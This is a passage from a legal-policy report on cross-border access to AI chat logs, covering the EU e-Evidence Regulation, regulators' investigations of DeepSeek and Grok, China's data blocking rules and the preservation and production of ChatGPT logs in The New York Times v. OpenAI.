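The Regulation began to apply before most member states were ready. In March 2026 the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not fully adopted the accompanying directive on offices and representatives (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). By August only eleven had adopted the necessary laws, according to a Bird & Bird lawyer writing on Conventus Law. *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that Portugal published its law two days after the start date and gave providers six months to appoint someone to receive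 orders.

Germany had its law in place, but according to it-daily's *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force*, only 193 of the about 9,000 providers the government expected had registered by the deadline. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, could receive orders but could not yet issue them. For access to AI logs, this is less damaging than being unable to receive orders, because foreign prosecutors mainly need Ireland to receive theirs.

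Lawyers disagree about what happens where a country has not passed its law. According to the Bird & Bird lawyer, the Commission's informal guidance from July is that a provider cannot receive orders if it cannot yet designate an office or representative there. *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026), from the Dutch law firm Houthoff, advises companies to prepare anyway, since authorities elsewhere may try to send orders. It also reports that the secure computer system for sending orders was not yet working. Authorities can use other channels in the meantime, and the deadlines still apply.

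Authorities had begun to issue requests by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). There are no official figures on how many succeeded or how long they took, so it is unclear whether providers are meeting the legal ten-day deadline. The Commission's first annual statistics are due by June 2028.

### A chat that will disappear in 30 days

Suppose a prosecutor in Hamburg is investigating an attempted poisoning. The suspect, who lives there, has deleted a chatbot conversation, which the provider will permanently erase in 30 days. The provider, a US company, stores the conversation in the United States and has a legal representative in Dublin. The prosecutor acts on day 0.

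With mutual legal assistance alone, the chat would survive only if someone happened to contact the provider in the first 30 days. The best-known estimate for requests to the United States is the 2013 average of about ten months. At that pace, an answer would arrive around day 300, about 270 days after the chat was deleted. Salgado's more recent estimate for Canadian requests is three to six months, and even three months would be 60 days too late.

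If the prosecutor first requests preservation through the Budapest Convention's contact network, an American official tells the provider on day 1 to preserve the chat. US law provides for 90 days of preservation and a 90-day extension, which lasts until about day 181. The average answer comes about 120 days after that, so the officials must get a warrant to the provider sooner or find a way to extend the preservation. If they do, the prosecutor gets the chat around day 300. However, the US preservation rule is part of the SCA, so a provider outside that Act might be free to ignore the request.

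If the Second Protocol were in force between Germany and the United States, and both accepted the relevant articles, a direct order could produce the suspect's account details by about day 30. A request through the US government could take until day 65 for account details and day 90 for traffic data. The prosecutor would learn who had used the account and when, but would still need mutual assistance to read the chat. If the suspect were about to poison somebody else, the emergency procedure could produce the chat much sooner, though it has no fixed deadline.

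Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a judge approves the order, and the provider's Dublin representative receives it on day 1. The provider must preserve the chat immediately and hand it over by day 11, 19 days before it is due to be deleted. In an emergency, the provider has eight hours to hand it over. If the provider objects that US law forbids disclosure, the chat stays preserved while a German court decides, with no fixed deadline.

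| Route | Chat frozen | Likely answer | What the prosecutor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assistance alone | Probably too late | About day 300 | Nothing |
| Preservation, then mutual assistance | Day 1 | About day 300 | The chat, if the freeze lasts |
| Second Protocol, no emergency | Only with a separate preservation request | Day 30 to day 90 | Account details and traffic data |
| e-Evidence | Day 1 | Day 11, or later if the provider objects | The chat, unless US law blocks it |

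A prosecutor could combine these routes. A European Preservation Order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. If the prosecutor sends a mutual assistance request to the United States within that time and confirms this to the provider, the provider must keep the chat for as long as the request takes. Judge-Raza notes that preservation does not itself require disclosure, so the American ban is much less of a problem. The prosecutor would still wait about ten months but would not lose the evidence.

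This assumes that the chatbot falls under the Regulation and that the prosecutor learns of the chat in time. An e-Evidence order can still work if the provider receives it on day 29, but no route can recover the chat on day 31.

### The Canadian order against OVH

Some courts order companies to produce data held abroad without going through a treaty. In April 2024 the RCMP obtained a production order for customer data linked to four IP addresses at OVH, a French cloud company, in a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. The order named both the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary, and covered subscriber information and metadata but not content.

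A French blocking rule prohibits companies from giving such data to foreign authorities outside treaty channels. The ministry office that administers it wrote in May 2024 and January 2025 that direct disclosure to the RCMP would be illegal. heise's *Canadian Court* reports possible penalties of six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 per violation. If OVH obeyed French law, it risked contempt of court in Ontario.

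OVH asked the Ontario Court of Justice to revoke the order, arguing that the parent did not operate in Canada, that the subsidiary did not control the data, and that French law forbade disclosure. It had offered to preserve the data, and France had promised to expedite a mutual assistance request. The prosecutors replied that OVH presented itself online as one global business and had a "virtual presence" in Canada. The subsidiary had answered an earlier order about an IP address hosted in Germany, and France rarely enforced its blocking rule.

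The judge upheld the order against both companies. She accepted that the French law applied but saw no real risk of prosecution, and she held that police may choose between a production order and the treaty. In her view, the national security interest outweighed the respect courts owe foreign law.

In *What digital sovereignty?* (privacylawyer.ca, 2025), Canadian privacy lawyer David Fraser criticises the ruling. The judge relied on the 2018 Craigslist decision, but Craigslist had already said it would comply with a Canadian order, whereas OVH refused. Fraser also argues that a subsidiary does not control its parent's records just because it passes on a request as a favour. Treating past help as proof of control would give subsidiaries a reason to stop helping. And if Canadian courts disregard French law because France seldom enforces it, French or Chinese courts can do the same to Canadian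 law.

His strongest point is that the order was unnecessary. OVH had the data and was willing to keep it, and France had offered a quick lawful route. The need for speed is a good reason to bypass a treaty when a log is about to be lost, but a much weaker one when the company has agreed to preserve it. The prosecutors' best answer is that a promise to expedite doesn't guarantee the data by a certain date, and they may not be able to wait in a national security investigation.

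The case was under appeal when Fraser wrote in December 2025. The ruling also complicates Geist's (2026) view that Canadian production orders have no force abroad. Canadian police cannot enforce an order in Paris, but OVH has data centres and a subsidiary in Canada, where a court can penalise it for not complying. A company with no Canadian assets would be harder to penalise.

The same reasoning would be harder to apply to ChatGPT conversations. The OVH case involved no content, and the judge could dismiss the French penalties as unlikely. An American company that discloses chats in breach of the SCA could face lawsuits from its users, so a judge could not dismiss that risk as easily.

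### Incidents that are not crimes

Like the CLOUD Act agreements, these instruments apply only to criminal cases, which excludes regulators and safety institutes. Under the e-Evidence Regulation's recitals, the offence must also have already taken place.

Harm caused by an AI agent can be a crime even if nobody intended it. In Germany, negligently causing death carries up to five years in prison and negligently causing injury up to three, so both meet the Regulation's threshold for obtaining content. If a hospital's AI agent gave a patient a fatal dose, a German prosecutor could investigate the people who deployed it and seek its logs. Orders are also available where the law holds a company, rather than a person, responsible for the offence.

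But suppose the agent had prescribed the same dose and a nurse had noticed in time, or that it had accidentally erased a company's database. Hacking and data damage offences generally require intent, so there might be no crime to investigate in either case. Engineers could learn as much from the near miss as from the death, since the model made the same mistake.

Opening a criminal case to get the logs would not necessarily make them available to safety investigators either. Under the Regulation's recitals, authorities should process personal data obtained through these orders only for preventing, investigating or punishing crime and for the rights of the defence. So a prosecutor who obtained the hospital agent's logs could not simply forward them to a safety institute that wanted to know whether other hospitals were at risk.

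## DeepSeek and Grok: regulators facing a provider based abroad

Regulators cannot use the criminal evidence treaties for their own investigations, so they usually have to deal with a foreign provider directly. In 2025 privacy regulators in Europe and South Korea did this with DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that stored its users' conversations in China and had no office in the EU. A year later several authorities investigated Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. The network has an Irish company and an office in Paris, but its senior management is in the United States.

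In both cases the authorities mostly wanted to know how the service worked, such as where prompts went or how the company had assessed a risk. Nothing public indicates that any of them obtained a user's private chats.

### What Italy, Berlin and South Korea asked of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app topped the US app store in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, wrote to DeepSeek's two Chinese firms, in Hangzhou and Beijing. Christakis and Raj report in *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) that the Garante asked what personal data the firms collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China.

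The firms replied the next day but gave the Garante very little of the information it wanted. They said that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. But the GDPR does apply to a company abroad that offers services to people in the EU, and the Garante found that Italians could still use DeepSeek's website. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened a formal investigation. The ban was still in force a year later.

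Berlin's data protection commissioner moved more slowly. In May 2025, after several German authorities had begun a joint investigation, the commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did not comply. In June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report suspected illegal content to a hosting service. The service must consider the report but does not have to agree with it. Apple and Google left the app in their German stores.

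Christakis and Raj object that such notices make Apple and Google judge a complicated GDPR dispute, and that authorities in different countries could send them contradictory notices about the same app. These objections are fair, but the commissioner had few good alternatives, because Italy's formal ban had not made DeepSeek more forthcoming either.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) sent its questions by email because DeepSeek had no representative in the country. Within days it found that DeepSeek was passing users' data, including their prompts, to TikTok's developer, ByteDance, and other companies. At the PIPC's request, DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores on 15 February, though people who already had it could keep using it.

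The PIPC then learned much more than the European authorities had. DeepSeek's privacy policy had mentioned collecting users' "keystroke patterns and rhythms". The company told investigators that it had drafted this passage before deciding what to collect and had never collected such data. It also said that it sent data to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a ByteDance cloud business, for security and to improve its interface. The PIPC considered it unnecessary to send the full text of prompts, and DeepSeek blocked new transfers on 10 April.

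On 24 April the PIPC published its findings. It told DeepSeek to destroy the data it had already transferred, find a legal basis for any future transfers, keep a full privacy policy in Korean and establish a legal presence in the country. DeepSeek accepted and put the app back in Korean stores on 28 April, just over ten weeks after withdrawing it. The recommendations became binding, and DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its compliance.

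Privacy regulators and safety investigators can disagree about whether to keep a log. Destroying the transferred prompts protected users, but a safety investigator might have wanted them preserved to study how the model had behaved.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated in Korea

Christakis and Raj attribute the difference to Korea's stronger enforcement, its structures for keeping companies accountable and DeepSeek's commercial incentives. The PIPC had previously ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data (Christakis, *DeepSeek and the China data question*), an order that an AI company may fear more than a fine.

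Enforcement is probably only part of the explanation, because Italy's regulator, the Garante, also had a record of tough enforcement. It had banned ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, a penalty OpenAI appealed. Market size does not explain much either. DeepSeek's downloads grew by 960% in the nine months after its breakthrough, so it could do without Italy, but it could presumably have done without Korea too.

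The authorities' demands also differed. DeepSeek could satisfy the PIPC by rewriting its policy, deleting some data and ending transfers to one recipient, while keeping its servers in China. The Berlin regulator objected to storing the data in China at all. Meeting that objection might have meant building a separate European service or proving that Chinese law protects personal data about as well as EU law does, proof DeepSeek could hardly supply on its own.

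The PIPC also gave DeepSeek a clear way to return to the market, whereas the Garante imposed its ban two days after its first letter. And DeepSeek had to satisfy one privacy regulator in Korea but many in Europe. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. DeepSeek had no such establishment, so each national authority could act separately, and authorities in 13 European countries did. The European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate such cases only after Italy's ban.

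We cannot separate these explanations with only one company and a few regulators to compare. DeepSeek eventually made some changes in Europe. It added a section for European users to its privacy policy in February 2025 and let them opt out of having their data used for training. In late May it appointed an EU representative, as the GDPR requires, but Christakis writes that it did so only after Greek enforcement action. It still collected Europeans' data directly and stored it in China.

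### Whether typing into a Chinese chatbot is a "transfer"

Berlin relied on Chapter V of the GDPR, but Christakis thinks this was the wrong part of the law. Under the Board's guidelines, a transfer has to meet three conditions:

1. The sender is an organisation to which the GDPR applies for the processing in question.
2. It passes the data, or makes it available, to another organisation.
3. The recipient is in a country outside the European Economic Area.

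A person in Berlin who types into DeepSeek's app is not such an organisation, so she makes no transfer. The Board's guidelines give the example of a woman in Italy who orders a dress from a website run from Singapore and conclude that Chapter V does not apply.

On this reading, Chapter V can be stricter with a Chinese company that has made itself easier to regulate by opening a European subsidiary. The company must meet Chapter V's conditions whenever the subsidiary sends data to China, while a competitor that stays out of Europe and collects the data directly does not. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok, which has an Irish company, €530 million in May 2025, mostly for letting staff in China access European users' data.

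Christakis replies that DeepSeek must still follow the rest of the GDPR when it collects data directly. It needs a legal basis for using the data, must tell users how it uses their data and must keep the data secure. He argues that the security duty is especially important given China's laws on state access. These duties partly close the gap, but a regulator would have to show that the storage was insecure. Pointing out that the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate would not be enough.

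Berlin also had a better argument than the one Christakis criticises. Its press release mentioned "Chinese data processors", companies that handle data on DeepSeek's behalf. If DeepSeek passed Europeans' prompts to Volcano Engine, as it did with Koreans' prompts, an organisation subject to the GDPR gave data to another organisation in China. That seems to meet all three conditions, even though the data was already in China. Under DeepSeek's own policy, Europeans' data may reach China either by "direct provision" or by "a transfer that we or a third-party make". The direct-collection argument is therefore probably right about the user's original message, but it may not cover what DeepSeek did with that message afterwards.

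None of this would prevent a regulator in Berlin from getting a log from Hangzhou, because Chapter V limits transfers out of Europe and the log would be coming in.

### China's rules on giving data to foreign authorities

Chinese law could prevent DeepSeek from sending that log. Article 36 of the 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in China from providing data requested by foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, from the same year, imposes the same ban for personal information. A 2018 law on international criminal assistance separately forbids giving evidence for a foreign criminal case without official consent.

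A company that breaks Article 36 can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence. Neither article makes an exception for foreigners' data, so both would apply to a German user's chats stored on a server in Hangzhou.

The articles do not define a "law enforcement" body. The Chinese term commonly includes administrative agencies that enforce regulations, so a cautious company would assume it covers the Garante or the PIPC. It is less clear that the term covers a foreign AI safety institute with no enforcement powers.

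China's localisation rules require operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle personal information on a large scale, to store in China the data they collect there. These rules do not appear to have forced DeepSeek to keep Europeans' chats in China. The company could have stored the chats on rented servers in Frankfurt, though its staff in Hangzhou might still have had access to them.

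There is no public sign that DeepSeek invoked the blocking rules against any of the three authorities. It said it refused Italy because EU law did not apply to it. In Korea it explained its data flows in some detail, and either it had approval to do so or nobody treated the explanations as stored data. European regulators worried mainly that Chinese authorities could read Europeans' chats. Access for Europe's own investigators hardly came up, because they had not asked for particular users' conversations.

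If a regulator did want one conversation, it could ask the user for it. A German can show the chats in her account to a German authority without the Chinese government's approval, because Article 36 binds people and organisations in China. That would not work if the user was the suspect or had deleted the chat.

DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. A hospital in Hamburg that runs one on its own computers keeps the logs itself, and China's blocking rules do not apply to them. An investigator would then have to deal with the hospital instead of a Chinese company, although DeepSeek would still hold the model's training records.

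### The US rule on bulk data

The United States also restricts data going to China. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has banned or limited certain deals that would give China, a few other countries or people linked to them access to sensitive data about large numbers of Americans. The rule covers, for example, health or financial data on more than 10,000 people and biometric data on more than 1,000, even if the data has been de-identified.

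Chat logs are not one of the listed categories, but a large collection of them would contain a lot of health information. An American provider that sold such a collection to a Chinese company could break the rule. If the provider hired a Chinese contractor to review the chats, it would have to meet US security requirements. The rule excludes "personal communications", which may or may not include what people write to a chatbot.

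The US rule does not stop Americans from using DeepSeek. The main type of deal it bans is data brokerage, defined as a sale or similar arrangement in which the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people concerned. Direct collection therefore falls outside this part of the rule, much as it falls outside Chapter V of the GDPR.

The rule would rarely affect an investigation of a single incident either. One suspect's chats are far below the thresholds, and giving them to an investigator free of charge is not obviously a commercial deal. It could matter more if an American company wanted to sell a Chinese laboratory access to a large set of logs for safety research.

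### Investigating Grok in Brussels, London and Dublin

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that the chatbot produced at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Because people could send these requests to Grok's account on X and see the results there, investigators could see some of the evidence without X's help, but they needed that help to find out what the company had known about the risk and what safeguards it had tested.

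| Authority | What it wanted | Legal basis | Known result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Internal documents and data on Grok; evidence of how X assessed its risks | Digital Services Act | X ordered to keep documents until the end of 2026; investigation open |
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Information on risks and safeguards on X | Online Safety Act 2023 | Extensive information; one fault found and corrected; investigation open |
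| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator | How X and xAI used personal data in making and running Grok | UK data protection law | No findings known |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | How X used Europeans' personal data in the images | Irish Data Protection Act 2018 and the GDPR | No findings known |
| Paris prosecutors | X's recommendation algorithm; later, evidence about Grok | French criminal law | X refused to provide the algorithm; police searched its Paris office |

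In early January 2026, the Commission first ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, extending an earlier order about X's algorithms. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier explained that officials doubted X's compliance and needed to be able to see the documents if they asked for them (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). The order did not itself give the Commission any documents.

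On 26 January the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission can demand information, interview people and carry out inspections, according to PPC Land. It can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act.

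Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A retention order cannot preserve an assessment that X never wrote, but its absence may itself be evidence, since the law required X to assess the risks of its service. After studying the legal and technical links between X and Grok, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system and belonged in the reports, though X could argue that it is a separate product.

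On 3 December, four weeks before the retention order was due to expire, she said the investigation was still unfinished. In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with the Act, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). That plan probably concerned earlier breaches, for which the Commission had fined X €120 million, and did not settle the Grok case.

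Ofcom has described the results of its requests in more detail. It contacted X on 5 January, opened an investigation a week later and sent legally binding requests for information the week after that. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to answer accurately, completely and on time. By October it had "an extensive amount of information", according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The evidence showed that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age. X corrected this at once, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. The fault was not directly related to the Grok reports that had prompted the investigation, which shows that a regulator with broad access to records can find problems it was not looking for.

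Ofcom could investigate an illegal image that Grok made on X, but not the same image made by the same model on the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, which includes Grok's images on X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act does not generally cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. Ofcom could still ask xAI whether the standalone service had adequate age checks for pornography.

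The two privacy regulators did not face that limit. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into both X and xAI on 3 February, covering how they had developed and ran Grok. Two weeks later the Irish commission began an inquiry into X's Irish company over images involving Europeans' personal data, according to IDPC's *Irish Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X* (2026). As in British Columbia, privacy law was the regulators' basis for demanding records.

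### The search in Paris and the request to Washington

The French case began as a criminal investigation into X's algorithms in January 2025, a year before the scandal over Grok's images. On 19 July prosecutors sent X a judicial request for its recommendation algorithm and offered a secure channel for delivering it. X refused, calling the investigation politically motivated. X said prosecutors had also asked for real-time data, but prosecutors told Reuters they wanted only the algorithm (ThePrint, *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*).

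Prosecutors later widened the investigation to cover Grok's posts denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France, and then its sexual deepfakes. On 3 February 2026 French police searched X's Paris office with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. Corbet (2026) reported in *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* that prosecutors had asked Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April, and had summoned employees as witnesses.

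What the police took is not public. A search of an office gives them the papers and computers there, but X's algorithm and Grok's training records may be on servers elsewhere. French police may copy data they can reach from a computer on the premises, but if they know the data is stored abroad, they must respect the limits in international agreements.

X complained that prosecutors were pressuring managers in the United States by targeting French staff who were not the focus of the investigation. It also accused the prosecutors of ignoring international treaty procedures for obtaining evidence, according to Cyber Daily's *Paris X office raided by French police, Musk summoned for questioning* (2026).

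France did ask for help through those procedures, but in an April letter to the French justice ministry, the US Justice Department rejected several requests, including attempts to compel interviews with Musk and other X executives. Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) reports this, citing the Wall Street Journal, which had seen the letter. The department wrote that France was using its criminal law to "regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment.

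Paris prosecutors told Reuters that they had no knowledge of the letter (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). This is consistent with the Journal's account, since the letter was addressed to the ministry. An xAI official thanked the Justice Department for its refusal, according to WDEZ. The published accounts focus on the interviews, and it is unclear whether France also asked for Grok's logs or internal documents.

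Mutual assistance treaties commonly allow a country to refuse a request that would harm its essential interests, and American courts would protect much of the speech that France wanted to investigate. But child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States too. French prosecutors combined it with Holocaust denial and a dispute about algorithms, which made it easier for the United States to refuse to help with the whole investigation. A separate request limited to the abuse material might do better, because it would be harder to reject as an attack on free speech.

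The French case continued after the United States refused to help. Musk did not appear on 20 April, and in May the prosecutors passed the investigation to judges with wider powers. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. If they did not answer a summons, a judge could issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors had also told American authorities they suspected someone had stirred up the deepfake controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies.

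French judges can now also use the e-Evidence Regulation to order X's representative in the EU to produce the prompts of a user suspected of making child abuse images, though X could object that US law forbids disclosure. They could not use the Regulation to obtain the recommendation algorithm or Grok's safety tests, because neither is a user's data.

### What gave the authorities leverage

A local office is most useful to investigators when the people or records they need are there. French police could search X's local office, but they apparently didn't get the algorithm they had requested seven months earlier, and the office didn't bring Musk to Paris. Lawfare contrasts him with Pavel Durov, head of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police arrested when he landed in Paris in 2024. Durov is a French citizen, while Musk is an American with his government's support.

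Ofcom got further with binding requests to X, which wanted to stay in the British market. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to have the site blocked. These threats are weaker against a company like DeepSeek. Griffiths (2026) warned a House of Lords committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act*, that fines are particularly hard to collect from overseas sites with no assets in Britain. Ofcom also cannot get a site blocked merely because its owner has not paid a fine.

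In 2023, a ban by Italy's Garante got OpenAI to improve its privacy notices and let users opt out of training, and the regulator lifted the ban within weeks. Its ban on DeepSeek produced no comparable result. DeepSeek had less reason to comply, because OpenAI wanted to operate in Italy and DeepSeek had just written that it had no plans to. The Garante also had little left to threaten DeepSeek with once it had imposed the ban.

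South Korea's negotiations produced the fastest complete result of any of these investigations, but the PIPC also had leverage. DeepSeek's app was out of Korean stores during the talks, and the PIPC could have gone on to issue orders. Negotiation also suited the information the PIPC wanted. A company may be willing to explain its data flows to get back into a market, but less willing to hand over records that could help convict its executives.

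The consent of the provider's home government mattered most in the French case, where prosecutors wanted to question people in the United States who did not want to be questioned. The US refusal did not forbid X to cooperate, and X could still have given France its algorithm. China's blocking rules would be more restrictive, because without Beijing's approval DeepSeek could not lawfully give a foreign court or police force a chat stored in Hangzhou.

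## Keeping, deleting and de-identifying ChatGPT logs: The New York Times v. OpenAI

As far as the public record shows, the regulators investigating DeepSeek and Grok obtained no private chats. But a group of American news organisations, including The New York Times, won access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations through a copyright lawsuit in New York. They accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission and of letting ChatGPT reproduce the articles for people who have not paid. To test the second accusation, they wanted to see what ChatGPT had told its users. Although the lawsuit is about copyright rather than safety, it tested whether a provider can keep chat logs and share them without revealing who wrote them.

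### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. In January 2025 the news organisations asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could store the deleted chats separately or anonymise them and, if not, what its legal reason was. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

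In *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve and separate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a privacy law might require their deletion. OpenAI wrote to her the next day that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people and organisations, but she left the order in place.

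OpenAI already held tens of billions of chats, far too many to read, so both sides expected to study a sample. Wang was concerned partly because a sample of the surviving chats would be misleading if the deleted ones were different. She gave the example of a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the chats.

In a brief of 3 June 2025 to Sidney Stein, the district judge above her, OpenAI answered that nobody had shown that users behave this way, and that at least 99.994% of the chats would be irrelevant by the news organisations' own estimate. Its best argument was that business customers could not be using deletion to hide evidence in API logs, because those logs expire automatically after 30 days and customers could not pick out individual ones to delete. Stein rejected the challenge on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To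 Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

The order applied to consumer ChatGPT, the Team plan and the ordinary API, but not to the Enterprise and Edu plans or to customers with zero data retention.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had to hold data from April to September. It kept this data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) added in October that nobody outside the company would receive the data "at this time". The data probably starts in April because chats deleted late that month were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived.

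### What the GDPR changed for European users

For more than four months, a US court order overrode Europeans' deletion requests along with everyone else's. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, unless a company needs it for legal claims. OpenAI might have relied on that exception. When it addressed whether the order violated the GDPR, it wrote only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

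European and British users did better when the parties negotiated an end to the order. Under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which Wang approved on 9 October, OpenAI no longer had to keep logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. The document contains no reason for the exclusion, but *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) attributes it to privacy compliance, the obvious explanation. Because the parties had agreed to the exclusion, no judge had to decide whether the GDPR required it.

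Despite the exclusion, OpenAI had to go on preserving logs from accounts associated with around 100 website domains that the news organisations had listed, wherever the requests came from. The list includes British and Spanish sites, such as liverpooldigest.co.uk and labrujuladigital.es.

The exclusion applied only to the separate store of chats that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted. The 20 million conversations came from chats that OpenAI had retained as usual, and OpenAI did not mention excluding Europeans when it publicly explained how it chose them. In a brief of 24 November 2025, OpenAI warned that anyone in the world who had used ChatGPT in the past several years might be affected. The GDPR therefore probably reduced what OpenAI had to store, but there is no public sign that it removed any European chats from what the court ordered OpenAI to hand over.

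The authorities listed in OpenAI's briefs against handing over the sample include no European law. They also omit the Stored Communications Act, which US courts generally read as barring a covered provider from giving the content of messages to private litigants. OpenAI did raise that Act in California in 2026, when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed.

### From 20 million chats to 108 million

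In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats. They later asked the court for 120 million and eventually accepted 20 million. The sample had to be large because they estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would be relevant to their claims, or 200 to 1,200 chats in 20 million. A sample of 100,000 might contain only one relevant chat.

OpenAI had expected to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats, but the news organisations wanted the whole sample. OpenAI offered to search for particular terms and for runs of words that matched the articles. For everything else, it proposed using classifiers, software that sorts conversations by type without anyone having to read them.

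On 7 November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of it. In her view, OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details, together with the court's existing confidentiality order, would not protect users. She also cited a case in which music publishers obtained a sample of 5 million records from Anthropic. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered its sample.

In December Wang explained that even chats containing no news articles were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on how people use ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to make the other side depend entirely on OpenAI's classifiers. But in its brief of 10 December 2025, OpenAI raised the serious objection that a federal appeals court had in 2010 criticised a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without first limiting them to relevant ones. The appeals court did not think a confidentiality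 order was enough, because such an order would not prevent the initial disclosure. OpenAI also complained that Wang had let the Times withhold its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models.

Stein upheld the production orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

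In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together the two orders cover 108 million logs. Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* gives the same figure, although its phrase "a further 108 million" could suggest a total of 128 million.

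| Chats | Number | Period | European and British users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept under the preservation order | Not public | April to September 2025 | Excluded from October 2025, except for listed accounts |
| First production order | 20 million | December 2022 to November 2024 | No exclusion mentioned |
| Second production order | 88 million | Before OpenAI's filter | Not public |

### Removing identities from the logs

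OpenAI stores old chats in compressed form, so it had to retrieve and decompress each one before running software to remove identifying details. It started this work in August 2025 and expected to finish at the end of November. The software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, and OpenAI also mentioned removing passwords. The software was not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify someone, such as a medical history, a trading strategy or confidential source code.

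Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times's outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired could read the chats, but the Times could not make them public outside the court process. OpenAI also wanted the lawyers and consultants to read them only in a secure environment.

The software seems to have removed too much as well as too little. On 15 January 2026 Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo them quickly with a lighter touch, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). Both problems can occur in the same chat, because software can delete every place name and figure from a conversation about a divorce and still leave the intimate details.

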